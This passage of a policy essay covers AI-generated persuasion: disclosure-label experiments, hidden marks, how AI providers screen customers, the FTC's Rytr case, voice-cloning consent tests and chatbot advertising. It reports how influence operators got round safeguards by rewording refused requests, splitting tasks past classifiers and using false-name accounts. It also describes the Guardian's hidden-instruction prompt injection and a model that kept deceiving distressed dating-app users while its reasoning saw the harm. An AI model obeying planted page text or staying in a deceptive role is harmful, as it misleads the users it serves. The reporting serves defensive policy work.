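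This is good evidence about honest arguments but weaker evidence about deceptive ones, because the researchers corrected factual errors in the messages before using them. The description "expert AI model" is also more flattering than the labels platforms use. Even without a label, 31% of readers thought AI had written the text. The experiment also made sure that people read the label, whereas people scrolling through a feed may never notice one.

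Other experiments have found larger effects, mostly on what people think of the source or the text. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a random sample of British adults, half of whom saw a text labelled as AI-generated. Earlier studies had relied on volunteers from online panels and produced conflicting results. The 2025 experiment found that the label lowered the text's perceived accuracy but had limited other effects.

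*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a similar split. In one experiment, people who learned that advice came from AI rated its source as less competent but were just as willing to use or share it. In another, people judged arguments labeled as AI significantly less persuasive than identical ones labeled as human, especially when the human was described as an expert. The second result conflicts with Gallegos and colleagues, though people may judge an argument unpersuasive and still be moved by it.

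The wording of the label also matters. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews work by Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues that compared process labels, which describe how the content was made, with harm labels, which warn that it may mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts. Labels that only described the content as AI-made did little to reduce people's desire to engage with it, and harm warnings worked better. Harm labels are harder to apply at scale, though, because someone has to judge whether each post is misleading, while a platform can apply a process label automatically by reading a mark.

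### Why people can doubt a source and still agree

One possible reason labels can lower trust without changing opinions is that people can judge an argument separately from its author. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that logical, fact-based writing is credible whatever its source, and that AI models tend to write that way. If so, a label should matter more when the message depends on the speaker's identity. For example, a made-up doctor's recommendation would lose much of its force once viewers knew the doctor wasn't real, but a list of statistics would lose very little from an AI label.

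A label on the Bündchen video might have worked less well than that reasoning suggests, even though the whole appeal came from her face. In experiments by Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026), people watched fake videos of someone confessing to wrongdoing, with a warning that the video was a deepfake. The videos still influenced judgments of the person, even among viewers who believed the warning. People apparently find it hard to set aside something they have seen and heard.

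A label may also tell readers too little. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that a source label puts an item in a category without supplying evidence about the item itself. Some readers infer more than the label states. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people distrusted headlines labelled as AI-generated, even when the headlines were true, because they assumed AI had produced them with no human involvement.

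Sponsorship labels are a useful comparison because, unlike AI labels, they give the audience a reason to expect bias by revealing that a company paid for the recommendation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Martin Eisend and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 61 papers. It found that disclosure made people more likely to recognise the material as advertising and to resist it, and lowered their opinion of the brand and of the source's credibility.

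That difference suggests that a law against deceptive persuasion should put more weight on disclosing who paid for a message than on disclosing that AI was used to make it. The effects in these experiments depend on people noticing the disclosure, and people often miss disclosures in programme credits and small print. The studies mostly concern consumer products, so it is less certain that naming the sponsor of a political message would have the same effect.

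### What labels do to everything else

When a platform puts warnings on only some false posts, people can find the rest more credible, because they take the missing warning as a sign that someone has checked them. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* notes that the effect persists even when researchers explain to participants how the labelling works.

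AI labels seem to have a similar side effect. In one experiment that *Unspectacular Feed* reviews, labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI images. But participants treated the label as a test of truth, so they also became more inclined to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images.

Whether labelling helps overall therefore depends on how many deceptive items get a label. Let c be the share of deepfakes that platforms label, D the average fall in belief in a labelled one, and U the average rise in belief in an unlabelled one. If all the deepfakes reach audiences of the same size, labelling reduces total belief in them only if

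c × D > (1 − c) × U

If platforms label a third of deepfakes, as in the 2026 sample of sensitive posts, labelling reduces belief in deepfakes overall only if it lowers belief in the labelled ones by more than twice as much as it raises belief in the others. If platforms labelled 61%, the fall would need to be only about two-thirds as large as the rise. This condition leaves out human-made falsehoods, which people also believe more when they have no label, and true posts that people believe less when they have one. Nobody has measured the fall and rise in belief in deepfakes on a working platform, so it is uncertain whether labelling currently does more good than harm. However, a platform that labels very few deepfakes could make matters worse.

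One study suggests that the effect of AI labels may change as AI content becomes more common. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues showed people human-written Airbnb host profiles and told them that AI had written some or all of the profiles. People trusted the supposedly AI-written profiles less only when they thought the set also included human-written ones. If most of what people see carries an AI label, the label may stop lowering trust and may also stop making unlabelled items look genuine.

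### Labels as evidence for investigators

Hidden marks are useful even if viewers don't notice a label or change their minds, because police, journalists and researchers can read them. The European Commission lists regulators, independent researchers, civil society groups, the media and platforms among those who benefit from the marking rule.

Suppose a reporter collects 200 videos of different "local residents" opposing a power station, posted by apparently unrelated accounts. If the marks show that the same AI system made all of them on the same afternoon, that is strong evidence of a single campaign. In California each file should also carry a unique identifier, which could help the AI company find the account that made it. The digital signatures on phone calls help investigators in much the same way.

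Platforms can also act on the marks by reducing the reach of mass-produced AI material or looking harder at ads that use it. Instagram reported to an EU database that 9.3% of its moderation decisions between January 2025 and September 2026 concerned content it had tagged as synthetic media, and it removed or demoted nearly all of that content. Removing or demoting a post may protect viewers better than labeling it, because they never see it or are less likely to, but it also carries a greater risk of over-blocking.

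Marks can also help honest speakers. As convincing fakes spread, people can dismiss real recordings as AI-made. From January 2028, makers of cameras and voice recorders sold in California must let users embed data showing that a device captured the recording. A journalist who has filmed a politician taking a bribe could then offer evidence that the video is real. Unlike labels on AI content, these marks give honest people a reason to keep them intact.

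As with viewers' labels, the evidence will work best against careless people. Indicator fooled five of six detectors, which suggests that a determined campaign could remove the marks or confuse the tools that read them. But investigators need only one intact file to get a lead, whereas a label protects viewers only on the copies they see. Campaigns that produce thousands of files are likely to make mistakes with some.

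A mark identifies the AI system but not the person who used it. California's free checking tools generally may not reveal personal information without that person's consent, which is sensible, since most people who make AI images have done nothing wrong. An investigator therefore has to ask the AI company who the customer was, and the company can answer only if it checked the customer's identity and kept the records.

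## How well can AI providers screen their customers?

An AI provider can sometimes catch deceptive persuasion before anyone sees it, because its customers have to describe what they want. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have used these requests to shut down propaganda operations, fake-news networks and a chain of fake dating apps. The people they caught had often revealed what they were doing, and nobody knows how many others they missed. Most of this screening is voluntary.

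### What a provider can see

A customer who opens an account with an API provider usually supplies an email address or phone number and a way to pay. The provider then receives every prompt and produces every answer, so it knows their timing, volume and content. It also receives any system prompt, the standing instructions a business gives the model before the business's users start typing. An ad network, by contrast, usually gets only the finished ad.

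The fullest account of this view is *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A social media site usually notices a covert campaign once its posts are circulating, but Anthropic may see people planning the campaign, picking targets and drafting the material.

Anthropic concedes that it cannot itself see an operation once it goes live. The text might appear anywhere, under any name, and Anthropic has to rely on public reporting, other platforms' data and outside researchers to find it. It may also never learn who paid for the text. In one case it traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency but could not confirm which clients had commissioned the articles.

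A provider is only slightly better able to judge whether a claim is true. When a firm in Istanbul had Claude help compile allegations against Malaysian politicians and campaigners, the model searched for evidence and found none. Claude similarly warned someone working for a Russian state media operation that claims were unverified, and that person told it to drop the caveats.

Some customers hide the little that a provider can see. Resellers pass many people's requests through one account. Some business services also promise "zero data retention", meaning that the provider does not keep the content. Anthropic says that in one ten-day period, the Chinese AI company Moonshot sent Claude almost 300,000 requests from its own customers through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Those customers thought they were using Moonshot's model, so an identity check on the account holder would have revealed nothing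 about them.

### Why honest and deceptive requests look alike

In 2026 someone in Kenya used Claude to write tweets in batches of 50. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The same person used the same template, word for word, to promote Kenyan shops.

Such tweets become deceptive when 50 accounts posing as unconnected citizens post them, and the provider doesn't see that step. If the minister's office had posted all 50 under its own name, readers would have known who was speaking. A campaign might also ask for 50 versions so that real supporters could choose one to send.

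The Kenyan operator gave a strong hint of deception by telling Claude to make the posts look like spontaneous grassroots commentary. Others were even less careful. Someone in rural Bangladesh generated invented stories with a program called "fake_news_3.py", and Iranian officials who had hidden their location repeatedly named their own institutions in conversation. An operator who asked only for "50 short posts in different styles" would have left much less evidence.

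The dating apps show how little a single conversation may reveal. A studio in China advertised its more than 20 apps as fully human, although Claude was playing about three-quarters of the people in the feed. The system prompt read like one for an ordinary role-play or companion service, which many people use knowing that they are talking to software. The studio lied in its advertising, and Anthropic found that neither the deception nor the charging scheme was visible in any single exchange.

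A provider has to judge the account and its pattern of use. Refusing all requests for political persuasion would mostly turn away campaign staff, charities and students, because deceptive users are a small minority. Even a good ad filter blocks mostly honest ads for the same reason.

### The controls in use

Every large provider has a usage policy that forbids fraud and covert influence. The rest of the system tries to enforce it.

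| Control | What it does | How operators have got past it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regional blocks | Refuse service in countries such as China, Russia and Iran | Disguised their location or bought access from resellers |
| Model refusals | The model declines a harmful request | Reworded it or asked for something milder |
| Classifiers | Software scans prompts and answers for signs of misuse | Split the job into parts that look innocent |
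| Identity checks | The customer must prove who they are or lose access | Used accounts in false names |
| Account bans | Close the accounts and sometimes the whole organisation | Opened new accounts |
| Information sharing | Passes names, domains and methods to other companies | Used several AI companies for different parts of the job |

Google lists similar measures for its Gemini models: classifiers, protections inside the model and disabling accounts. Anthropic does not check everyone's identity, but it can demand proof of identity when its systems detect warning signs, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country. It bans accounts that fail the check.

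A refusal usually blocks the worst request but doesn't stop the rest of the operation. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real individuals as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the story to anonymous sources instead. The Malaysian project negotiated milder wording each time the model refused. In a separate malware and phishing case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the user broke the work into small pieces.

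Refusals can still matter. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (February 2026) reported that ChatGPT had declined to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same user had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, which let OpenAI see the whole effort.

Bans are easy to escape. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic closed a platform that covertly resold Claude access to biologists, but its operator returned within days. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes automated systems that register premium AI accounts in bulk and pool them. Some of these users were hackers, but a propagandist could buy the same service.

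Information sharing is the best control against displacement. OpenAI noticed that the Kenyan operator, whom it had dealt with before, was back on its platform and tipped off Anthropic, which then found the operator's Claude account. Sharing also helps when operators split a job between companies. The dating studio used Claude for conversation, another company's small model to suggest replies to its paid human workers, and an image model for the profile pictures, so each company saw only its own part. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) likewise reports that threat actors may use different AI models at different points in an operation.

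### What the companies found

OpenAI has published threat reports since 2024, in which it usually groups the banned accounts into "clusters" and often assesses how far an influence campaign spread. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to make its existing routine faster and less error-prone, and a Russian operation that had come back after an earlier ban.

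By June 2026, OpenAI had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China, according to its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) adds that the accounts generated posts, asked for code to automate social media logins, and had ChatGPT polish work reports that described the operators' own security precautions.

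OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the "International Burke Institute", a self-described expert community based in Israel. The campaign filled this plausible-looking institution with AI-written posts and a "sovereignty" index, then used social media to send people there. Paganini's *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (2026) notes that it used no dramatic deepfakes or bot army.

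Anthropic rates most of its influence cases on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far a campaign spreads between platforms and communities. Category One means the campaign stayed within one community on one platform.

| Operation | Claude accounts removed | What Anthropic found elsewhere | Category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russian operator, Central African Republic | 1 | Daily broadcasts on an FM station | Four |
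| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | 3 | Posts on channels close to the Revolutionary Guards | Three |
| Bangladeshi fake-news producer | 29 | Matching videos on several platforms | Three |
| Operator linked to UAE officials | 1 | About 300 fake influencer accounts | Three |
| French advertising agency | 1 | About 70 fake news sites and 8,913 articles | Two |
| Turkish firm targeting Malaysia | 1 | About 1,000 fake X accounts | Two |
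| Iranian exile opposition (MEK) | Number not given | The group's own broadcasts and social accounts | Two |
| Kenyan tweet writer | 1 | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | One |
| Staff and contractors for Russian state media | 4 | Articles, posts and at least one item on air | Not rated |

The scale depends more on where content spreads than on how many people it reaches. The Bangladeshi videos were rated Three because they appeared on several platforms, although Anthropic found no sign of an audience beyond those accounts. The French agency's network published in about 20 languages and drew little visible response.

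Most of these campaigns failed to attract an audience. This is consistent with the persuasion experiments, because their participants were paid or recruited to read the message, whereas a new website has to find its readers. AI has made text much cheaper to produce but hasn't made readers easier to find. The Russian campaigns reached people mainly because a radio station and state broadcasters already had listeners. Anthropic also stopped some operations early, which partly explains their small audiences.

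Scams need fewer people. Over two weeks in April 2026, the dating studio ran more than 4,700 AI personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people and handled about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per person. Users paid to keep talking, and some told the personas about serious illness or acute distress. In a few of the cases Anthropic sampled, the model's reasoning identified the harm, but the model stayed in character.

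Google has been more dismissive of AI's contribution to influence campaigns. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that propagandists had used Gemini for research, drafting and translation, but that this use had not given them breakthrough capabilities. The group had not found the resulting content in circulation. It did find suspected voice clones of real journalists in videos by the pro-Russian campaign Operation Overload, but did not say whose tool had made them. SecurityBrief reported that by September Google had still seen no interactive AI bots working successfully in live influence campaigns.

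Anthropic's September cases include one very close to that. People linked to the exiled Iranian opposition had Claude study roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know. Google and Anthropic may both be right about their own customers, but someone who read only Google's reports would have underestimated what was happening on Claude.

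### How much do they miss?

The companies choose which cases to publish, and the successes they report don't show how often their screening fails. Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable and novel ones, not as typical misuse. Two of the nine influence investigations began with outside tips. OpenAI provided the tip in the Kenyan case, and researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, provided the one in the Central African case. So operations do get past Anthropic's own detection, at least for a time.

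Regulators could estimate how many deceptive operations have used a provider's model by applying a method that biologists use to count fish. In an invented example, journalists working only from social media identify 20 operations that used one provider's model, and the provider had already banned eight of them. Its catch rate would be about 40%. If it had banned 30 operations in all, that rate would imply a total of about 75.

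The method assumes that the journalists and the provider find operations independently, but careless operators are easier for both to find, so the real total would probably be higher than the estimate. Journalists also need to know which model wrote a text, which is difficult unless the text carries a hidden mark. A regulator could instead open test accounts, run harmless imitations of known campaigns through them, and count how many the provider catches. Either method would produce more useful information than a list of bans.

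### The case against Rytr

In 2024 the FTC tried to hold Rytr, an AI provider, responsible for what its customers might do. Rytr sells subscriptions to an AI writing assistant, which then included a "Testimonial & Review" tool that turned a short input into a detailed, genuine-sounding review. The FTC alleged that the tool's "likely only use" was to produce fake reviews and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, in some cases within a single month, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*.

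The complaint, part of a group of cases called Operation AI Comply, relied on two theories. The first was "means and instrumentalities", under which a business that gives others the means to mislead the public is itself breaking the FTC Act. The second was that offering the tool was an unfair practice because it was likely to cause consumers substantial harm that they could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by any benefits.

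Rytr settled, and the final order of December 2024 banned it from selling any service dedicated to, or promoted for, writing customer reviews or testimonials. Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented. Ferguson argued that the theory would apply equally to the makers of pencils, printers and billboards, and objected to outlawing an AI tool "merely because of the possibility that someone might use it for fraud".

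Ferguson later became chairman, and on 22 December 2025 the FTC set aside the Rytr order. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the agency's first action under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which required the FTC to review past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which courts and the agency had accepted the means-and-instrumentalities theory: when a supplier gave sellers deceptive marketing material, when the product was deceptive by nature, and when the supplier knew or had reason to know that a buyer would use it to break the law. The FTC concluded that none applied to Rytr, because its customers had created the reviews, the tool could also draft an honest review for a real customer to edit, and the complaint did not allege that anyone had published a fake review.

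That last gap is serious and was probably enough to defeat the case. The comparison with pencils is weaker. A pencil maker doesn't see what its customers write, whereas Rytr's records showed how many reviews each subscriber had generated. Nobody buys enough products in a month to review tens of thousands of them. An order requiring Rytr to question its heaviest users, and to cut off those without a good answer, would have spared honest customers and been easier to defend than a ban on the tool.

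No court tested either decision, because Rytr agreed to both. After the reversal, an American provider still takes a legal risk if it learns that a customer is faking reviews and keeps serving them. But this raises Arlen's problem with monitoring, because a company that studies its customers' behaviour, as Anthropic does, acquires knowledge that could be used against it. One that chooses not to look can claim ignorance unless the FTC can show that it had reason to know.

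### Tests of voice-cloning companies

Voice-cloning companies can screen customers more easily than companies that sell text, because a voice belongs to someone who can consent to its use. Two tests suggest that many did not check properly for that consent.

In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tried to make six voice-cloning tools produce five false statements in the voices of eight politicians. The tools produced a convincing clip in 193 of 240 attempts, or 80%. Three of the tools required a particular sample of the speaker's voice as a consent check, but the researchers made the sample with a rival company's tool, so weak checks at one company could undermine those at another.

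Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, assessed six voice-cloning companies in March 2025. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo had no technical means of confirming the speaker's consent. Their customers only had to tick a box or make a similar statement that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI made unauthorised cloning harder. Four of the six asked for no more than a name or email address to open an account.

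Ticking a box is the weakest form of an "ask" duty. Both tests are well over a year old, and the companies may have improved since. The tests measured what a determined tester could do, not how often customers do it.

A better check would have the speaker read a random sentence aloud live, then compare that recording with the voice to be cloned. This would stop most casual impersonation and take an honest customer a minute. Cloned audio could still defeat it, so companies would also need to detect synthetic speech and keep a list of prominent voices that nobody may clone without further proof.

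### Models that no provider controls

The controls described so far work only when the customer uses the provider's service. In 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported that a Russian fake-news network it calls CopyCop had turned to running its own open-weight models, based on Meta's Llama 3. No provider could therefore read the network's prompts or close its account.

Anthropic met the same limit in a surveillance case in Mali. A consultant had used Claude to design a phone-monitoring system for the state intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models. Anthropic banned the consultant and stopped the design work, but this did not affect the system.

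Deceptive persuasion does not require the most advanced models. In an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, GPT-4o, released in 2024, shifted readers' support for a policy by almost ten points. People can now download models of comparable strength, so screening by providers is a much weaker defence against persuasion than against tasks that only the most advanced models can do.

Even so, well-resourced operators kept using Claude. Iranian officials disguised their location to use it, and Russian state media staff built their newsroom routine around it, although both could have used open-weight models. They evidently thought the hosted model was worth the risk of exposure, perhaps because it wrote better or took less effort to run. Provider checks therefore still burden some capable operators, and they produce evidence that would not exist if those operators ran a model offline.

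### Which laws require a customer check?

China has the clearest screening duty. Since January 2023, its rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated or AI-altered content) have required providers to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone or identity-card number. Providers may not let unverified users publish through their services. Those that offer tools for editing faces or voices must also prompt users to get consent from the person shown or heard.

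The marking laws in the EU and California do not require an AI company to find out who its ordinary users are. California's law comes closer to policing customers, because a provider must act against a licensee that it knows has disabled the hidden marks. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which took effect in July 2024, makes companies liable for supplying tools whose primary purpose is to copy a person's voice or likeness without permission. This gives voice-cloning companies a reason to check consent, but the act does not specify how, and the maker of a general-purpose tool could argue that the tool has other purposes.

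In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for cloud computing companies, which rent out processing power. The rule would have required them to verify the identity of foreign customers and report some foreign training of large AI models. The department had not finalised the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it.

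The proposal was aimed mainly at cyberattacks and would probably not have covered a company that sells only its model's answers. But it would have reached some people whom AI providers cannot, because running a large open-weight model usually means renting computers. It would have missed smaller models, which run on hardware that people already own.

### Privacy, access and what a name is worth

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and politics. If providers linked every account to a passport number, a leak or a government demand could connect those conversations to their names, and some people would stop asking about these subjects. China's real-name rule shows that this fear is reasonable, since records used to identify fraudsters also identify dissidents. Regional blocks also harm ordinary users, since an Iranian student who hides their location to use Claude looks, at sign-up,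 much like the propaganda officials who got in the same way.

Advocates of checks reply that providers need not check everyone. Providers can ask for proof only after warning signs, as Anthropic does, or only from customers who want something risky, such as cloning another person's voice or running thousands of automated conversations. A specialist firm could check the document and tell the provider only that the customer had passed. These measures work well for people who use a chatbot occasionally, but they are less helpful to a small developer without the right papers or a company whose lawful political work keeps triggering the warning signs.

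Reading prompts also raises a privacy problem, since a hospital or law firm may be unable to use a service that stores its conversations. But a provider that stores nothing has little to investigate. In its biology cases, Anthropic concluded that classifiers alone could not reliably identify a user's intent, and that safe access would require retaining some data and checking who the user was. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such rules, but its reasoning applies equally to persuasion, where the content reveals even less about intent.

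The strongest practical objection is that verifying customers' names would often have changed little. The French agency and the Istanbul technology firm were real businesses and could presumably have produced registration papers. Identity checks would do more against the operator with 29 accounts or the resellers with thousands, although the consultants who studied Meta's Chinese advertisers found that AI tools could also forge the documents. To be useful, checks on high-volume customers would also need to cover what the messages are for, whose name they will appear under and who is paying. An agency that lied would at least have left investigators a signed false statement.

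## Should a chatbot have to say who paid for its answer?

When a propagandist uses an AI model to write posts, the AI company may never learn who is paying for them. A company that sells ads in its own chatbot knows who paid, much as a radio station knows who bought its airtime, so the sponsorship rule in section 317 suits chatbot advertising better than other AI businesses. But section 317 covers only broadcasters, and chatbot ads fall under general advertising law.

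### Ads below the answer and ads inside it

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, advertisers could reach users in 89 countries and more than 100,000 had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the ads' annualised revenue at $1 billion by the end of August.

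OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes a strict separation between ads and answers. Ads appear in their own box below the response, and only on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan. A separate system chooses them by relevance and advertisers' bids. The chat model has no access to an ad unless the user shares it. OpenAI accepts no political ads, keeps ads out of conversations about health or politics, and promises that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" ChatGPT's responses.

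Some details of ChatGPT's ads have already changed. In February, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said that if several ads fitted a conversation, the most relevant would come first, and did not mention bids. By June, OpenAI had replaced the "Sponsored" label with "Ad" and moved it from the top left of the box to the right, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Drops Sponsored Label For Ad Label* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which are paid for by businesses and talk with users who click their ads. Labelling the ad is not enough there, because everything the agent writes is paid persuasion.

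Google places ads inside the answers in AI Mode, its conversational search service, which has more than a billion monthly users. PPC Land's *Google AI Mode ads blend into answers* describes a reply to someone shopping for a coffee maker. One product in the middle of the list was an ad, with the same layout as the unpaid recommendations around it apart from a small "Sponsored" tag.

Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) announced tests of two more formats. In one, an ad can join a list of recommendations as a "Highlighted Answer". In the other, Google's Gemini model writes an ad to suit the user's question. Both include a product explanation by Gemini that Google calls "independent", although it appears only inside a paid ad. In October Google extended AI Mode ads to ten more countries and began showing them in answers to follow-up questions in the US (Sood, 2026,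 *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). Schwartz (2026, *Google AI Mode Multiturn Ads*) saw the follow-up ads live in early November.

Google's separate Gemini app may be next to carry ads. Dosi (2026), in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*, reports a Google DeepMind job listing that points to ads based on users' conversations. Anthropic, by contrast, pledged in February to keep Claude free of ads.

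Google and OpenAI both say that ads do not influence their chatbots' answers. Diaz Ruiz and Turner (2026), in *Advertising is coming to AI chatbots*, warn that sponsored conversations could still affect trust and search results. Users cannot check the companies' claim, but an auditor could if given a list of advertisers and the dates they started paying. The auditor could ask the same shopping questions every week and see whether the chatbot recommends a brand more often after it starts paying, using brands that never advertised as a comparison.

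### What happens when the model does the selling

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested what a chatbot could do without that separation. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a Kindle book, which they could keep or swap for a dollar. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page and the rest talked to one of five leading AI models. The researchers then asked whether participants had noticed any bias and which books the system had favoured. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero for detection.

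| How the system promoted the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

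Someone picking at random would have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Replacing a search page with a chatbot did not significantly change how often people chose sponsored books when the descriptions were neutral. That rate rose sharply when the researchers told the model to sell those books, and only 22% of that group reported noticing any bias.

The warning and labels lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Given the standard errors, the true drop could be at most about 12 points, which would still leave the share more than twice as high as on the search page. Hiding the intent made the model less persuasive, but it still influenced many people, few of whom noticed.

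The harm to these readers was small. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others, and people who talked to a persuasive chatbot kept their book about as often as everyone else. They also rated the experience more highly than people who used the search page. When the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in all three persuasion groups, including the one that had seen the labels, compared with 1.2 points on the search page. Hotels or lenders that pay for placement are not a random selection, so steering people toward them could do more harm.

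Disclosure may work better when it describes what the chatbot is trying to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared three groups, totaling 1,500 people. One saw no label, one was told that the chatbot was AI, and one was told that it was trying to persuade them. Disclosing the intent reduced persuasion. The AI label could add little because 98% of the people who saw no label already knew they were talking to a chatbot. About a fifth of the people told about the intent did not remember the disclosure afterwards.

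These findings are compatible, since the labels on the books may also have had a modest effect that the experiment was too small to confirm. They suggest that a label is a weak remedy once a model is arguing for the sponsor. A rule that lets sponsors pay for ad space but not for what the chatbot itself says would probably protect users more, and OpenAI already promises something close to this.

### The broadcasters' rule, applied to generated text

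If section 317 applied to chatbots, the payments that trigger it would include ad fees, sales commissions, free computing power and discounts on data. Its exemption for free records would also be useful, because a hotel that supplies its prices and photos for free is helping the chatbot answer. The chatbot would need to give notice only if the hotel got more prominence in return.

The chatbot equivalent of an announcement during the programme is a notice next to the recommendation, rather than in the terms of service or behind an icon. The notice should appear again if the user then asks which of the suggested hotels is nearest the station, because the payment still affects the choice. A voice assistant should say the notice aloud, and an agent that makes bookings for the user should give it before paying.

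The announcement must also name the sponsor. The label "Ad" does not do this, although the brand shown in the box usually does. But a booking site, a tourist board or a parent company may have bought the placement instead. The AI company has the contract and the bank details, so it can at least name its own customer. If that customer is a front, the AI company would have the same trouble identifying the real sponsor as the stations that sold time to committees.

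The 1960 duty to report payments along the production chain would be the hardest element to apply to chatbots. A hotel may pay a travel site for a place in its "ten best" list, and a chatbot may retrieve the list with a search tool and summarise it without the site's disclosure. Or a travel company may build an assistant on an API provider's model and instruct it, in the system prompt, to favour certain hotels in return for payment. The travel company should have to tell the user, because it took the money. The model provider should have to preserve any disclosure it receives and ask customers who run recommendation services whether anyone pays for placement. It should not be liable for a payment that nobody told it about and that it had no reason to suspect.

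### A hotel and its commission

In a hypothetical example, a user asks for a quiet hotel for three nights at about €140 a night. The software scores each hotel out of ten for how well it fits the request, then adds 0.01 points for every euro of commission the AI company would earn.

| | Garden Hotel | Harbour Hotel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fit with the request | 8.60 | 8.30 |
| Commission on €420 | 5%, or €21 | 15%, or €63 |
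| Points added for commission | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Final score | 8.81 | 8.93 |

The Harbour comes first, although the Garden fits the request better. Many websites would cover this with a line such as "We may earn a commission from some links", which is true and tells the user almost nothing. A notice that met all the elements of the broadcasting rule, and also explained the effect, could read:

> The Harbour Hotel pays us €63 if you book. That payment moved it above the Garden Hotel, which fits your request better.

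Few companies would want to print a notice saying that commissions affected their ranking, and many would probably stop counting commissions instead. The rule would then work even if nobody read the notice. If commissions did not affect the order, the company could say so: "Both hotels pay us a commission. It did not change the order."

The company's ordinary software should insert the disclosure of who paid, because a model instructed to sell might soften it. But if a company trained its model on which answers earned the most money, the bias would spread across every answer and nobody could say what a particular payment had changed. A notice on individual answers could not fix that, so a rule would have to restrict the training.

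### When the money goes the other way, or nowhere

AI companies pay publishers to use their articles, and News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Such payments don't require a sponsorship notice to users, because the publisher is receiving the money. But Adweek reported in 2024 that OpenAI's pitch to publishers included priority placement in its answers. If a publisher accepts a lower fee in return for more prominent links, the discount is a payment for promotion, like the lower royalties musicians accept in Spotify's Discovery Mode. A regulator would have to read the contracts to find out whether a publisher had made such a deal.

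A company's own products raise the same problem as Dick Clark's music holdings, because nobody pays the company to promote them. Most people who ask Google about phones know that it makes the Pixel, but fewer may know that it owns Fitbit. A short notice, "Google owns Fitbit", takes almost no effort to add and covers the case that section 317 missed.

Outsiders can also influence answers without paying the AI company. In December 2024 the Guardian built a fake product page for a camera and asked ChatGPT's search tool whether the camera was worth buying. The answer was balanced until the newspaper hid instructions on the page to give a favourable review. It then became entirely positive, even when the page also carried bad reviews. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites 33% of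 the time. Both tests are old for this technology, but planting text for chatbots to find still makes sense for anyone who wants to influence the answer itself rather than buy an ad.

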